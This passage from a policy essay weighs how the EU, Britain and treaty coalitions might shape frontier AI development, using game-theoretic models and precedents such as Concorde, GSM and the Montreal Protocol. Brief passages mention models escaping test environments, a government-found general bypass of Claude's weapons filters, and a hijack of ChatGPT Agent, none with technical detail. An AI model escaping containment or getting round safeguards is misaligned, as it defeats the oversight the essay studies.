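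Staffing is a weak point. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Pisonero Hernández had earlier counted 40 people working on safety, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office, and it discussed loss of control and recursive self-improvement at an October meeting. Member states have been slower, and by March 2026 only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point for national enforcement, 高 reports. Uuk also describes an open letter from several European safety groups, who point out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results.

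### Few governments copied the Act

The *de jure* effect has been small so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* blames the cost of the assessments and paperwork that European firms must complete before launch, whereas Britain and Japan let firms release a product first and monitor it afterwards. CEPA adds that a single scandal could revive interest in the Act as a ready-made template. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* names Chile as an imitator. South Korea's AI law, in effect since January 2026, also singles out high-impact uses and very large models, but its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Kaminski (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act is badly designed for export, partly because it leaves much of its substance to technical standards, which the next section covers.

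Companies have also copied less from the EU's AI Act than from its data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that AI developers around the world still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but that the AI Act has had little influence on those policies. Only the French company Mistral referred to the Act explicitly. This is at most a hint, because a law about model safety is unlikely to show up in privacy policies and the study ended before enforcement began. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggests that other countries are moving away from hard regulation but can still learn from Europe's attempt.

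### Rules on sale and models that nobody sells

The Act exempts research, testing and development. In October, lawyers disputed whether the AI Office could investigate the two accidents, because the models were still in testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official replied that the office won't enforce the Act during testing, but can step in if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the Commission has also asked developers whether their models run in environments they can't break out of.

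Even if the Commission wins this argument, it gains power only over internal accidents that reach Europe. A developer that trains a dangerous model, keeps it contained and uses it to build the next one has sold nothing in Europe. For example, a rule on sales would not have covered Mythos Preview's six weeks of internal use.

Suppose the developer also gains *V* from using a model in its own laboratories. It gets *V* whether it leaves the bloc, makes a separate version or complies everywhere, so *V* cancels out when it compares the three, just as the catastrophe does in Tan's model. Even if recursive self-improvement makes *V* very large, a market rule changes what the developer sells but not what it does with its best model.

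A bloc can get around this by making access to its market depend on how a company behaves elsewhere. Since 2013 the EU has banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals to meet its rules, even if the tests took place abroad. An AI law could similarly bar every product of a developer that doesn't protect its internal models in an approved way. The developer would then lose *s* × *M* by refusing, and would comply if internal safeguards cost less. But European officials would need to see inside American laboratories, and the US government, which objected even to a voluntary code, would probably resist.

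A government can regulate laboratories on its own territory much more easily than those abroad. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Europe can't easily copy this, because very little frontier development takes place there.

### Supersonic airliners

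The United States gave up building a supersonic airliner and then restricted the one that others had built. In March 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's 2707, which was far behind the British and French Concorde. Critics objected to the 2707's cost, noise and sonic boom, the shock wave a supersonic aircraft produces along its whole path. Congress could have kept funding it, so the United States was behind partly by choice, although Boeing's design also had serious technical problems.

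In April 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land because of the sonic boom. The FAA had proposed the ban in April 1970, while Congress was still funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, so the rule was not a response to the country leaving the race. But the airliner's cancellation did remove the American manufacturer that would have had the most reason to fight the ban.

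The United States was the world's largest market for air travel, and it controlled its own airspace and airports. Its ban on civil supersonic flight over land kept Concorde from flying at full speed on routes such as New York to Los Angeles. Local opposition also kept Concorde out of New York until November 1977, 18 months after it began flying to Washington. Britain and France had hoped to sell it to airlines around the world, but only British Airways and Air France ever flew their own, seven each.

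The ban was probably not the main reason for those poor sales. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued the final rule. Pan Am blamed Concorde's shorter range, smaller payload and higher operating costs compared with wide-bodied jets. Airlines had known for nearly three years that a ban was likely, so it may have influenced them, but Pan Am's reasons would have applied without it. Concorde carried about 100 passengers and used a great deal of fuel, and oil prices roughly quadrupled the following winter. The Soviet Union had no such ban at home, and its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, made only 55 scheduled passenger flights, although it was also unreliable.

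It was therefore mostly airlines that changed their behaviour, and they had several reasons to. The manufacturers went on building the same aircraft, which flew until 2003 wherever governments allowed it.

The American rule lasted for more than half a century. In June 2025 President Trump directed the FAA to repeal it and replace it with a noise standard, in an order titled "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight". By then American companies such as Boom Supersonic wanted to build supersonic airliners. A market rule is easiest to maintain when it doesn't burden domestic producers. That is currently true of Europe's rules for frontier models, but it would become less true if Europe built the shared model that Leicht describes.

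### Genetically modified wheat

Buyers can restrict a product even when no law does. Monsanto, an American seed company, developed a spring wheat that could survive its weedkiller Roundup, and in 2002 it asked the American and Canadian governments to approve it. On 10 May 2004 it shelved the project. No regulator had rejected the wheat, and the US Food and Drug Administration completed its safety review without objections two months later.

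Japanese millers and large European ones had said that they would not buy Monsanto's modified wheat. These buyers controlled a large part of the market, since the United States exports about half of its wheat. The Canadian Wheat Board, which sold western Canada's crop abroad, reported that more than 80% of its customers wanted a guarantee of unmodified wheat, and it asked Monsanto to withdraw. Robert Wisner, an economist at Iowa State University, estimated in 2003 that American growers of hard red spring wheat could lose 30% to 50% of their foreign sales and that their price could fall by about a third.

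Making a separate version was hardly possible because grain from many farms passes through the same silos, trains and ships. Keeping modified wheat apart would have been expensive and might have failed, so *F* in the formulas is very high. Buyers could therefore threaten the sales of farmers who never planted it, and many of those farmers turned against Monsanto. Buyers did act in 2013, when Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat after unapproved modified wheat turned up in an Oregon field.

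Monsanto's announcement emphasized other reasons. It said that the wheat had become less attractive than its other projects, and that farmers in the United States and Canada were planting about a quarter less spring wheat than in 1997. Farmers could also already buy a conventionally bred wheat that tolerated a different weedkiller. These reasons are compatible with the buyers' refusal, which made a shrinking crop an even worse investment. The adoption of modified soya supports the case that buyers mattered. American farmers took it up quickly in the same years, despite the same distrust in Europe, and most of it became animal feed and oil, which European buyers kept importing.

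The refusal changed the leading developer's behaviour, and the effect lasted about 16 years. In 2020 Argentina approved a drought-tolerant modified wheat on condition that Brazil, its main customer, agreed to import it, which Brazil did the following year. The United States cleared the same wheat for planting in 2024.

The wheat case turned out better for a cautious market than Concorde did, but the conditions were unusually good. Ordinary wheat makes equally good bread, so buyers lost almost nothing by refusing Monsanto's. European companies that refused the best AI models would have to use weaker ones while their competitors did not. Monsanto also had no use for wheat it couldn't sell, whereas an AI developer can use an unsold model to help develop its successor.

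## Writing technical standards and testing other developers' models

A cautious bloc that needs frontier models too much to refuse them can still write the technical standards that developers follow, or become so good at testing models that developers want its findings.

### Why an early text can win

A technical standard is a written specification that many firms agree to follow, such as the dimensions of a shipping container. Most firms would rather share a standard they dislike slightly than have none. Economists call this situation a coordination game.

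Suppose two blocs, North and South, each with a market of size 5, choose between standards A and B. North prefers A and South prefers B. A bloc earns one point for each unit of market, including its own, that uses the standard it chose, and two more points if it chose the standard it prefers. The table gives North's payoff first.

| | South adopts A | South adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| North adopts A | 12, 10 | 7, 7 |
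| North adopts B | 5, 5 | 10, 12 |

There are two equilibria, one where both blocs adopt A and one where both adopt B. If North publishes a complete text and commits its firms to it while South is still drafting, South gets 10 by joining and 7 by holding out, so it joins, and North's early work determines the result.

Now let North's market be 9 and South's 1.

| | South adopts A | South adopts B |
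|---|---|---|
| North adopts A | 12, 10 | 11, 3 |
| North adopts B | 9, 1 | 10, 12 |

North does better with A whatever South does, so South adopts A too. Publishing first no longer helps South, because North would earn 11 by ignoring South's text and 10 by accepting it. In general, a bloc gives way only if the other's market is worth more to it than getting its own preference. If North's bonus for A were 0.5 instead of 2, it would earn 9.5 by using A alone and 10 by joining South, so it would adopt South's early text even though South is tiny.

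A small bloc can therefore settle matters on which the large one has no strong view. In AI these might include the format of an accident report or how to run a hacking test. This does not apply to a rule that would delay the leaders by months, because they care a great deal about it.

Adopting a safety standard may not be a coordination game. Phone networks gain from compatibility, but an AI model works just as well if its rivals passed a different safety test, so a common test mainly reduces paperwork and helps customers compare models. If a standard requires expensive precautions, a developer may do best by ignoring it while everyone else complies. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and publishing a good standard first does not solve it.

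### GSM

Europe's digital mobile phone standard, GSM, is the usual example of a bloc that succeeded by setting a technical standard. In the early 1980s Western Europe had several incompatible analogue networks. The Nordic countries shared one system, Britain used another, and West Germany, France and Italy each had their own. American operators all used the same analogue standard from 1983.

In 1982 the association of European postal and telephone administrations set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to design a shared mobile phone system. Engineers compared prototypes in Paris in 1986. In Madeira in February 1987, most delegations supported a narrowband digital design, but France and West Germany wanted a wideband one. Ministers from those two countries, Britain and Italy settled the dispute in May. In September, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum in Copenhagen promising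 to open networks in 1991. A European directive had already reserved the same radio frequencies in every member state, so manufacturers could count on a large market before the specification was finished. The first GSM network opened in Finland in July 1991, and most of the others opened from 1992 onward.

American regulators let each mobile operator choose its digital technology. The industry association backed one design in 1989 and accepted a rival, Qualcomm's CDMA, in 1993. Some newer American operators bought GSM equipment instead, so the country ended up with three incompatible digital systems. By 2005 GSM networks had about 1.5 billion subscribers, roughly three-quarters of the world total, and large American operators had begun replacing their own systems with GSM.

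Judged by the four questions, this is a weak precedent for restraint. Europe was hardly behind, and not by choice. The Nordic analogue network opened in 1981, before the American one, and GSM was in service about as early as the first American digital networks. Europe spent the nine years between the first committee and the first network reaching agreement, and nobody involved wanted worse phones or a later launch.

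Europe controlled the frequencies, and most of its operators were state monopolies that could promise to buy GSM equipment. A cautious bloc has no comparable hold over AI developers. Many firms changed their behaviour, including the American manufacturer Motorola, which built GSM equipment and held a large share of the essential patents. The effect lasted about one generation of technology. Third-generation networks in the 2000s used a form of CDMA, which GSM's designers had passed over.

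GSM's designers specified an encryption method for calls, and then a deliberately weaker one for export to some countries outside Europe. Researchers broke the weaker one in 1999. Its users had got it with the rest of the specification, whether or not they had ever discussed how secure a phone call should be. A cautious author could likewise attach a strict safety requirement to a standard that people want for other reasons.

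### The committees that write AI standards

Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, write AI standards through a joint committee called SC 42, which they created in 2017. Countries join through their national standards organisations and have one vote each, so Denmark's vote counts as much as that of the United States. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

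Drafting standards takes years of unpaid work, and companies can spare the staff. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it takes part in SC 42 and in a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In Europe, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found in January 2025 that more than half the members of the main AI standards committee worked for companies or consultancies.

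SC 42 published a common vocabulary in 2022, guidance on risk management in early 2023 and its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, that December. In 2025 it added standards for assessing an AI system's impact and for the firms that issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews, and an auditor can certify that a company does this. Anthropic got its certificate in January 2025. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so a company with excellent procedures and a dangerous model could pass.

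The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have more power, because once the European Commission accepts one of their texts as a *harmonised standard*, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, has worked on AI since 2021. In 2023 the Commission asked for a set of standards by April 2025, but the committee missed that date. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to shortcuts, including skipping a final vote on some drafts, hoping to finish the main texts by the end of 2026. The first of these, on quality management, went out for public comment the same month. The Commission gave the missing standards as a reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

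JTC 21 also shows that an early text isn't always adopted. ISO/IEC 42001 was available before the AI Act became law, and adopting it would have saved years. Europe decided to write its own standard because the international one focuses on risks to the organisation using it, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. In the terms of the game, Europe's bonus for its own version was large. All this work concerns high-risk uses such as hiring software. For frontier models, the nearest thing to a European standard is the code of practice, which independent experts wrote in less than a year and most leading American developers signed.

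A standard that takes three years to agree on can still describe how a company should organise itself, but a specific test would be out of date before the vote.

### Testing without a frontier model

Britain has no frontier company of its own now that Google owns DeepMind, but it has the best-known government laboratory for testing other developers' models. The British government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, compared with 36 people in the European unit that evaluates models.

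AISI's access rests on agreements with developers. Companies give its staff a model, often some weeks before release, and sometimes a version with the safeguards removed, so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. The institute had no legal power to demand this access when it started. At Bletchley, the leading companies had agreed to government testing before release, but in April 2024 Politico reported that most of them had yet to provide access. That summer AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch. Together with its American counterpart, it published results for an upgraded version in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

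Developers agree to testing partly because they benefit from it. AISI works with Britain's intelligence and cyber agencies, which can judge better than most companies whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a network attack would help an attacker. A favourable government report also helps developers sell their models.

The institute publishes its tools as well as its results. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free program for building and running model tests, which other governments, research groups and some AI companies have adopted. Inspect is a small example of how a group can shape a standard by writing it early. Nobody strongly preferred a different tool, and everyone gains if one laboratory can rerun another's test.

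There are documented cases in which a developer changed something because of the institute:

- In September 2025 Anthropic described how AISI and the American testing centre, CAISI, had attacked the filters that stop Claude from helping with weapons. They found a general method of getting past the filters, and Anthropic said that it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, where it could have blocked the single example.
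- In the same month OpenAI reported that AISI had tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent in more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering fixes and others to better training for its filters. CAISI had separately found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI repaired within one business day.

These pass the counterfactual test better than most of what governments have done about AI, since the companies had looked for such weaknesses themselves and missed them. But both accounts come from the companies, which choose what to disclose, and every change strengthened a safeguard without changing the underlying model. Neither company said it had cancelled a model or slowed its research because of the institute. AISI has influenced how safely developers release their models, but there is much less reason to think it has affected the pace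 of development.

### Access that somebody else can end

A developer can give testers access to a model late. *Time* reported in August 2025 that Google had given AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, and 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its promises. Google denied this and faced no penalty. AISI also has to consider whether a harsh report will make developers less willing to give it access again. Nobody has shown that it softens its findings, though outsiders would find that hard to detect.

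The American government is the larger threat to the institute's access. Its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered all foreign nationals, including British testers. Washington could exempt allied institutes from any future order, and probably would if their work were useful to it, but the institute's access would then depend on two parties, either of which could withdraw it.

More testing institutes would help a little. Germany formally announced its own AI security institute on 31 August, after contacts with the British and French institutes had begun, according to LawAI, which studies AI law. Current proposals would give it a narrow technical role and no regulatory powers. If several institutes shared methods and staff, a developer would lose more by shutting them all out. But if each wanted its own copy of every model before release, a developer could make them compete and pick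 the quickest or most lenient.

An institute can also make itself harder to exclude by testing models that developers cannot withhold from it. It can test open-weight models as soon as the weights are published, and closed models through the public service after release. AISI measured the followers' lag this way. These tests come too late to prevent a bad release, but a government can still use the results to warn its hospitals and banks.

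### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a single US-led institution to set AI standards and test models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he based it on FINRA, a private body that polices American brokers, is funded by them, and is overseen by a federal regulator. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

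The body would define the frontier by a set of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model exceeded the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first, these labs would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. The body would test for skill at hacking and biology, for deception and for attempts to get around safeguards, and would update its tests, perhaps every quarter. Once the method was shown to work, developers from any country would have to pass the tests before deploying a frontier model in the American market, whether or not they published the weights. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown.

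Hassabis wanted his proposed AI watchdog running within months, ideally before the end of the year, he said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Amodei and Altman broadly agreed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported two days later that all three supported outside testing before release and wanted the United States to set the terms.

ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raised the question of why foreign companies would submit to American approval. The only incentive Hassabis offers is access to the American market, so his plan relies on the same mechanism as the Brussels effect. Like the Brussels effect, it would not cover models that a company uses only in its own laboratories, unless the body used its power to coordinate a slowdown. Shortly before, China had called for a global organisation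 open to every country.

If a deliberately slower developer's models fell below the benchmark threshold, they would be exempt from testing, and the developer would no longer be a Frontier Lab with a part in the arrangement. The threshold would also leave models a few months behind the frontier untested, even though such models can already be good at hacking.

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead without government oversight, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported. They hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. A draft White House order for a body with federal oversight had failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier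 AI*. The heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting. OpenAI had already promised a voluntary effort "with or without government support".

According to 李, the new body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, which some of them thought too small for the job. They did not expect to include Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors, and one who had worked with an earlier industry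 group doubted that a new organisation would solve much.

The companies dropped the federal backing that lets FINRA fine a broker or expel it from the business. Nobody has said what the new authority could do to a member that broke its rules, and each of the three founders could presumably leave. A voluntary body can still settle questions where its members want a common answer, such as what counts as an accident. It would be much less useful for a slowdown, where each member gains if the others comply and it doesn't.

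The US government meanwhile took separate steps to oversee frontier developers. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By early December the force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills then before Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones.

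Foreign governments have no formal part in any of these plans, but the December deadline gives them an opening. Developers need auditors now, and the authority meant to certify auditors does not yet exist. A tested method that is ready now could become the normal way to audit frontier models, and AISI has had three years to develop one. American developers and officials have strong views about who may block a release but may well care less about who wrote the test.

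## Treaties begun by a partial coalition

Treaties let governments bind themselves more firmly than companies can. But no higher authority can punish a state that breaks its word, so a treaty lasts only if it is *self-enforcing*, meaning that members do better by staying in than by leaving. Most treaties also begin without some of the states that matter. A cautious bloc therefore has to know how many members it needs at the start and how other states will react.

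### How many members a treaty needs

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling asked how many people have to hold back together before they are better off doing so, even if nobody else joins. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied the same problem for treaties that no third party can enforce.

In a model with ten identical states, a state that restrains itself loses 3.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. A state that did this alone would have a net loss of 2.5, so none does. If *k* states sign a treaty and restrain themselves, each member gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*.

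| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

Four is the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating, and the only stable size. If one of the four leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the leaver's gain drops from 0.5 to zero. If one of five leaves, the other four continue, and the leaver's gain rises from 1.5 to 4. Larger groups therefore shrink to four. The ten states then gain 26 in total, compared with 65 if all took part, and each outsider gains eight times as much as each member.

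When restraint costs less, the treaty has fewer members. At a cost of 1.5, two members are enough and the other eight free-ride. At a cost of 9.5, all ten have to join, but each gains only 0.5. Economists call this a paradox because the treaties that attract the most members are those that offer the least gain. Barrett concluded that self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share a problem.

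Real treaties are larger than this. *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* (Harstad) reports that the average environmental agreement has 25 members. One explanation is that many of them require little of their members. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that a coalition can be large and grow over time if its members cooperate only partly. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) points out that the pessimistic consensus came from particular worked examples, like the one above.

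States differ greatly in AI capability. Suppose that restraint by the United States or China is worth 3.4 to everyone, restraint by each of eight other states is worth only 0.4, and each state loses 3.5 by holding back. The eight could not sustain a treaty by themselves, since each would gain only 3.2. The two powers could, since each would gain 6.8. In practice, a state with little AI would lose much less than 3.5 by holding back, so it could sign more easily, but its restraint would also achieve much less.

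### Outsiders that speed up, and members that stop trading

Outsiders may speed up when members slow down, as laggards often do in the two-player race models. If each outsider cancels a tenth of what every member's restraint achieves, the six outsiders to a four-member treaty cancel 60% of it, and each member gains 1.6 but gives up 3.5. The treaty now needs six members for each to come out ahead, with a gain of 3.6. If each outsider cancels a fifth, it needs eight, and a treaty with fewer than five would do more harm than good. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza likewise find that the size of a stable coalition depends on how outsiders respond.

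Members can push back by refusing to trade with outsiders. Go back to the original example, and suppose that trade is worth 1 to each state for every partner it has. Without a treaty, everyone gets 9 from trade. When a state joins the treaty, an outsider gains 1 from that state's restraint and loses 1 in trade with it, so outsiders always get 9. A state that joins *m* existing members gets

(*m* + 1) − 3.5 + *m* = 2*m* − 2.5

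A new member gets 7.5 if there are already five members and 9.5 if there are six. So six members are enough to make a seventh want to join, and then an eighth, until all ten are in and get 15.5 each.

Getting six states to join is difficult because six members who stop trading with the other four get only 7.5 each, less than the 9 each had without a treaty. They will carry out their threat to stop trading only if they expect others to join, and the four outsiders know this. A treaty can solve this problem with a clause that keeps it from taking effect until enough states have ratified it.

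Ordinary trade can also hold a coalition together without threats. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* starts from a basic model that allows at most three signatories and finds that stable groups can be significantly larger once countries trade fuel and goods. The larger groups did not bring correspondingly deeper cuts in emissions.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries took similar steps. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

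The United States, whose companies were among the largest CFC producers, accepted limits under the Montreal Protocol. Together, the signatories controlled most of the supply of CFCs and the main markets for them. The treaty could take effect only once at least 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and it did so in January 1989. A year later, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and they later extended the ban to products such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

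China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich members had set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. The fund and the trade ban probably both influenced their decisions. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. The treaty is still in force, and its members have tightened it several times.

The Montreal Protocol had two advantages that an AI treaty would lack. First, restraint cost little compared with its benefits. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country acted. In the example above, this corresponds to a cost below 1, so the largest player had no reason to free-ride. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes. Second, scientists can detect CFCs in the air, whereas a training run leaves nothing comparable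 for another country to sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

### The landmine ban

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a ban on anti-personnel mines. He bypassed the UN's disarmament conference, where any single state could block a text. In December 1997, 122 governments signed. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. The United States had asked for an exception for the mines defending South Korea, but the governments negotiating the treaty refused to weaken it to gain American support.

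Many members gave up a weapon they already had, and together they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. But they controlled nothing that the great powers needed. They relied on publicity, a strong campaign by charities, and the embarrassment of using a weapon that most of the world had banned.

This had some effect on the United States. Apart from a single use in Afghanistan in 2002, it has not laid these mines since 1991, and it stopped making them in 1997. But Congress had suspended exports in 1992, so American policy was already moving that way before Axworthy's invitation. The policy was also easy to reverse. Donald Trump loosened the limits on use in 2020, Joe Biden restored them in 2022, and in 2024 Biden sent mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty. The treaty probably had more effect on the open international trade in mines, which has almost disappeared. Russia has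 laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. Recorded deaths and injuries worldwide fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but were back above 5,700 in 2023.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025 that they were leaving the mine ban treaty, and were out by the end of the year. Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for that. The ban had held for nearly three decades among states that had little need of mines, but the first five to leave all border Russia, a powerful state that never joined. Similarly, the countries most likely to leave an AI treaty early are those that expect attacks from a state with better AI.

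### The Biological Weapons Convention

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The United States had one of the world's most advanced programmes and destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped that demand, and the convention opened for signature in April 1972. Nixon's decision probably made the treaty possible, or at least brought it forward.

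But the Soviet Union expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted it in 1992. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators later spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

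As far as anyone knows, the American renunciation of biological weapons has lasted for more than fifty years, because the country gave up little by it. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so it could be wrong about the Soviet Union for two decades without disaster. A leader that gave up frontier AI would have no obvious equivalent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing collapses if cheating can stay hidden for too long, and the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program for nearly twenty years.

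### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the launch of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Two weeks later, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

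The signatories promise common methods for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of test results and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut their models down, "including during training and internal use". This includes unreleased models, which the EU's market rules mostly do not cover. But no signatory promises to slow down, and the text sets no shared limit on risk, which is why the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth.

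The members control resources such as Dutch chip-printing machines, Japanese chip materials and Britain's testing institute, but the declaration doesn't make access to any of them depend on signing. Macron has suggested one such condition, arguing in a video message to a UN summit that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This would be the closest equivalent to Montreal's trade clause, and Google and Meta would find it hard to ignore in Europe. But France cannot close the EU's single market by itself, and only three of the 27 member states were on the list on 10 November.

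Outsiders would struggle to detect cheating. The Canadian copy of the declaration calls for quick results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management", and the later Dutch copy adds verification, but neither creates an inspectorate. Developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and no one can confirm that a shutdown mechanism works without testing it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to embedded evaluators in September, so the Call added little to what outsiders can see inside those two companies.

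An earlier call by other leaders had helped prepare for this. In September the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Germany, Spain, Singapore and South Africa signed the call but were not on the Paris list of 10 November. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so they would at least have to respond.

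### The call for a UN framework

The UN has the opposite problem, because nearly every country belongs to it but it controls almost nothing that developers need. At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and outside evaluation of advanced models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

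Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in September Guterres rejected the idea that companies or countries could solve the problem by slowing down separately. He said that isolated, uneven and unverifiable pauses won't work. The UN has no means of verification yet. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives every country the same evidence but does not inspect laboratories. In a speech to the Security Council the day after the summit, Guterres asked for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution.

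Small states can give a UN process legitimacy. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the governments at the UN's July meeting on governing AI were joining such a discussion for the first time. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a country should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and that this had to be a condition of buying it. No developer would change its product for Barbados alone, but a hundred countries could put the same clause in their contracts. The clause would protect buyers without slowing anyone down, so an American company might accept it.

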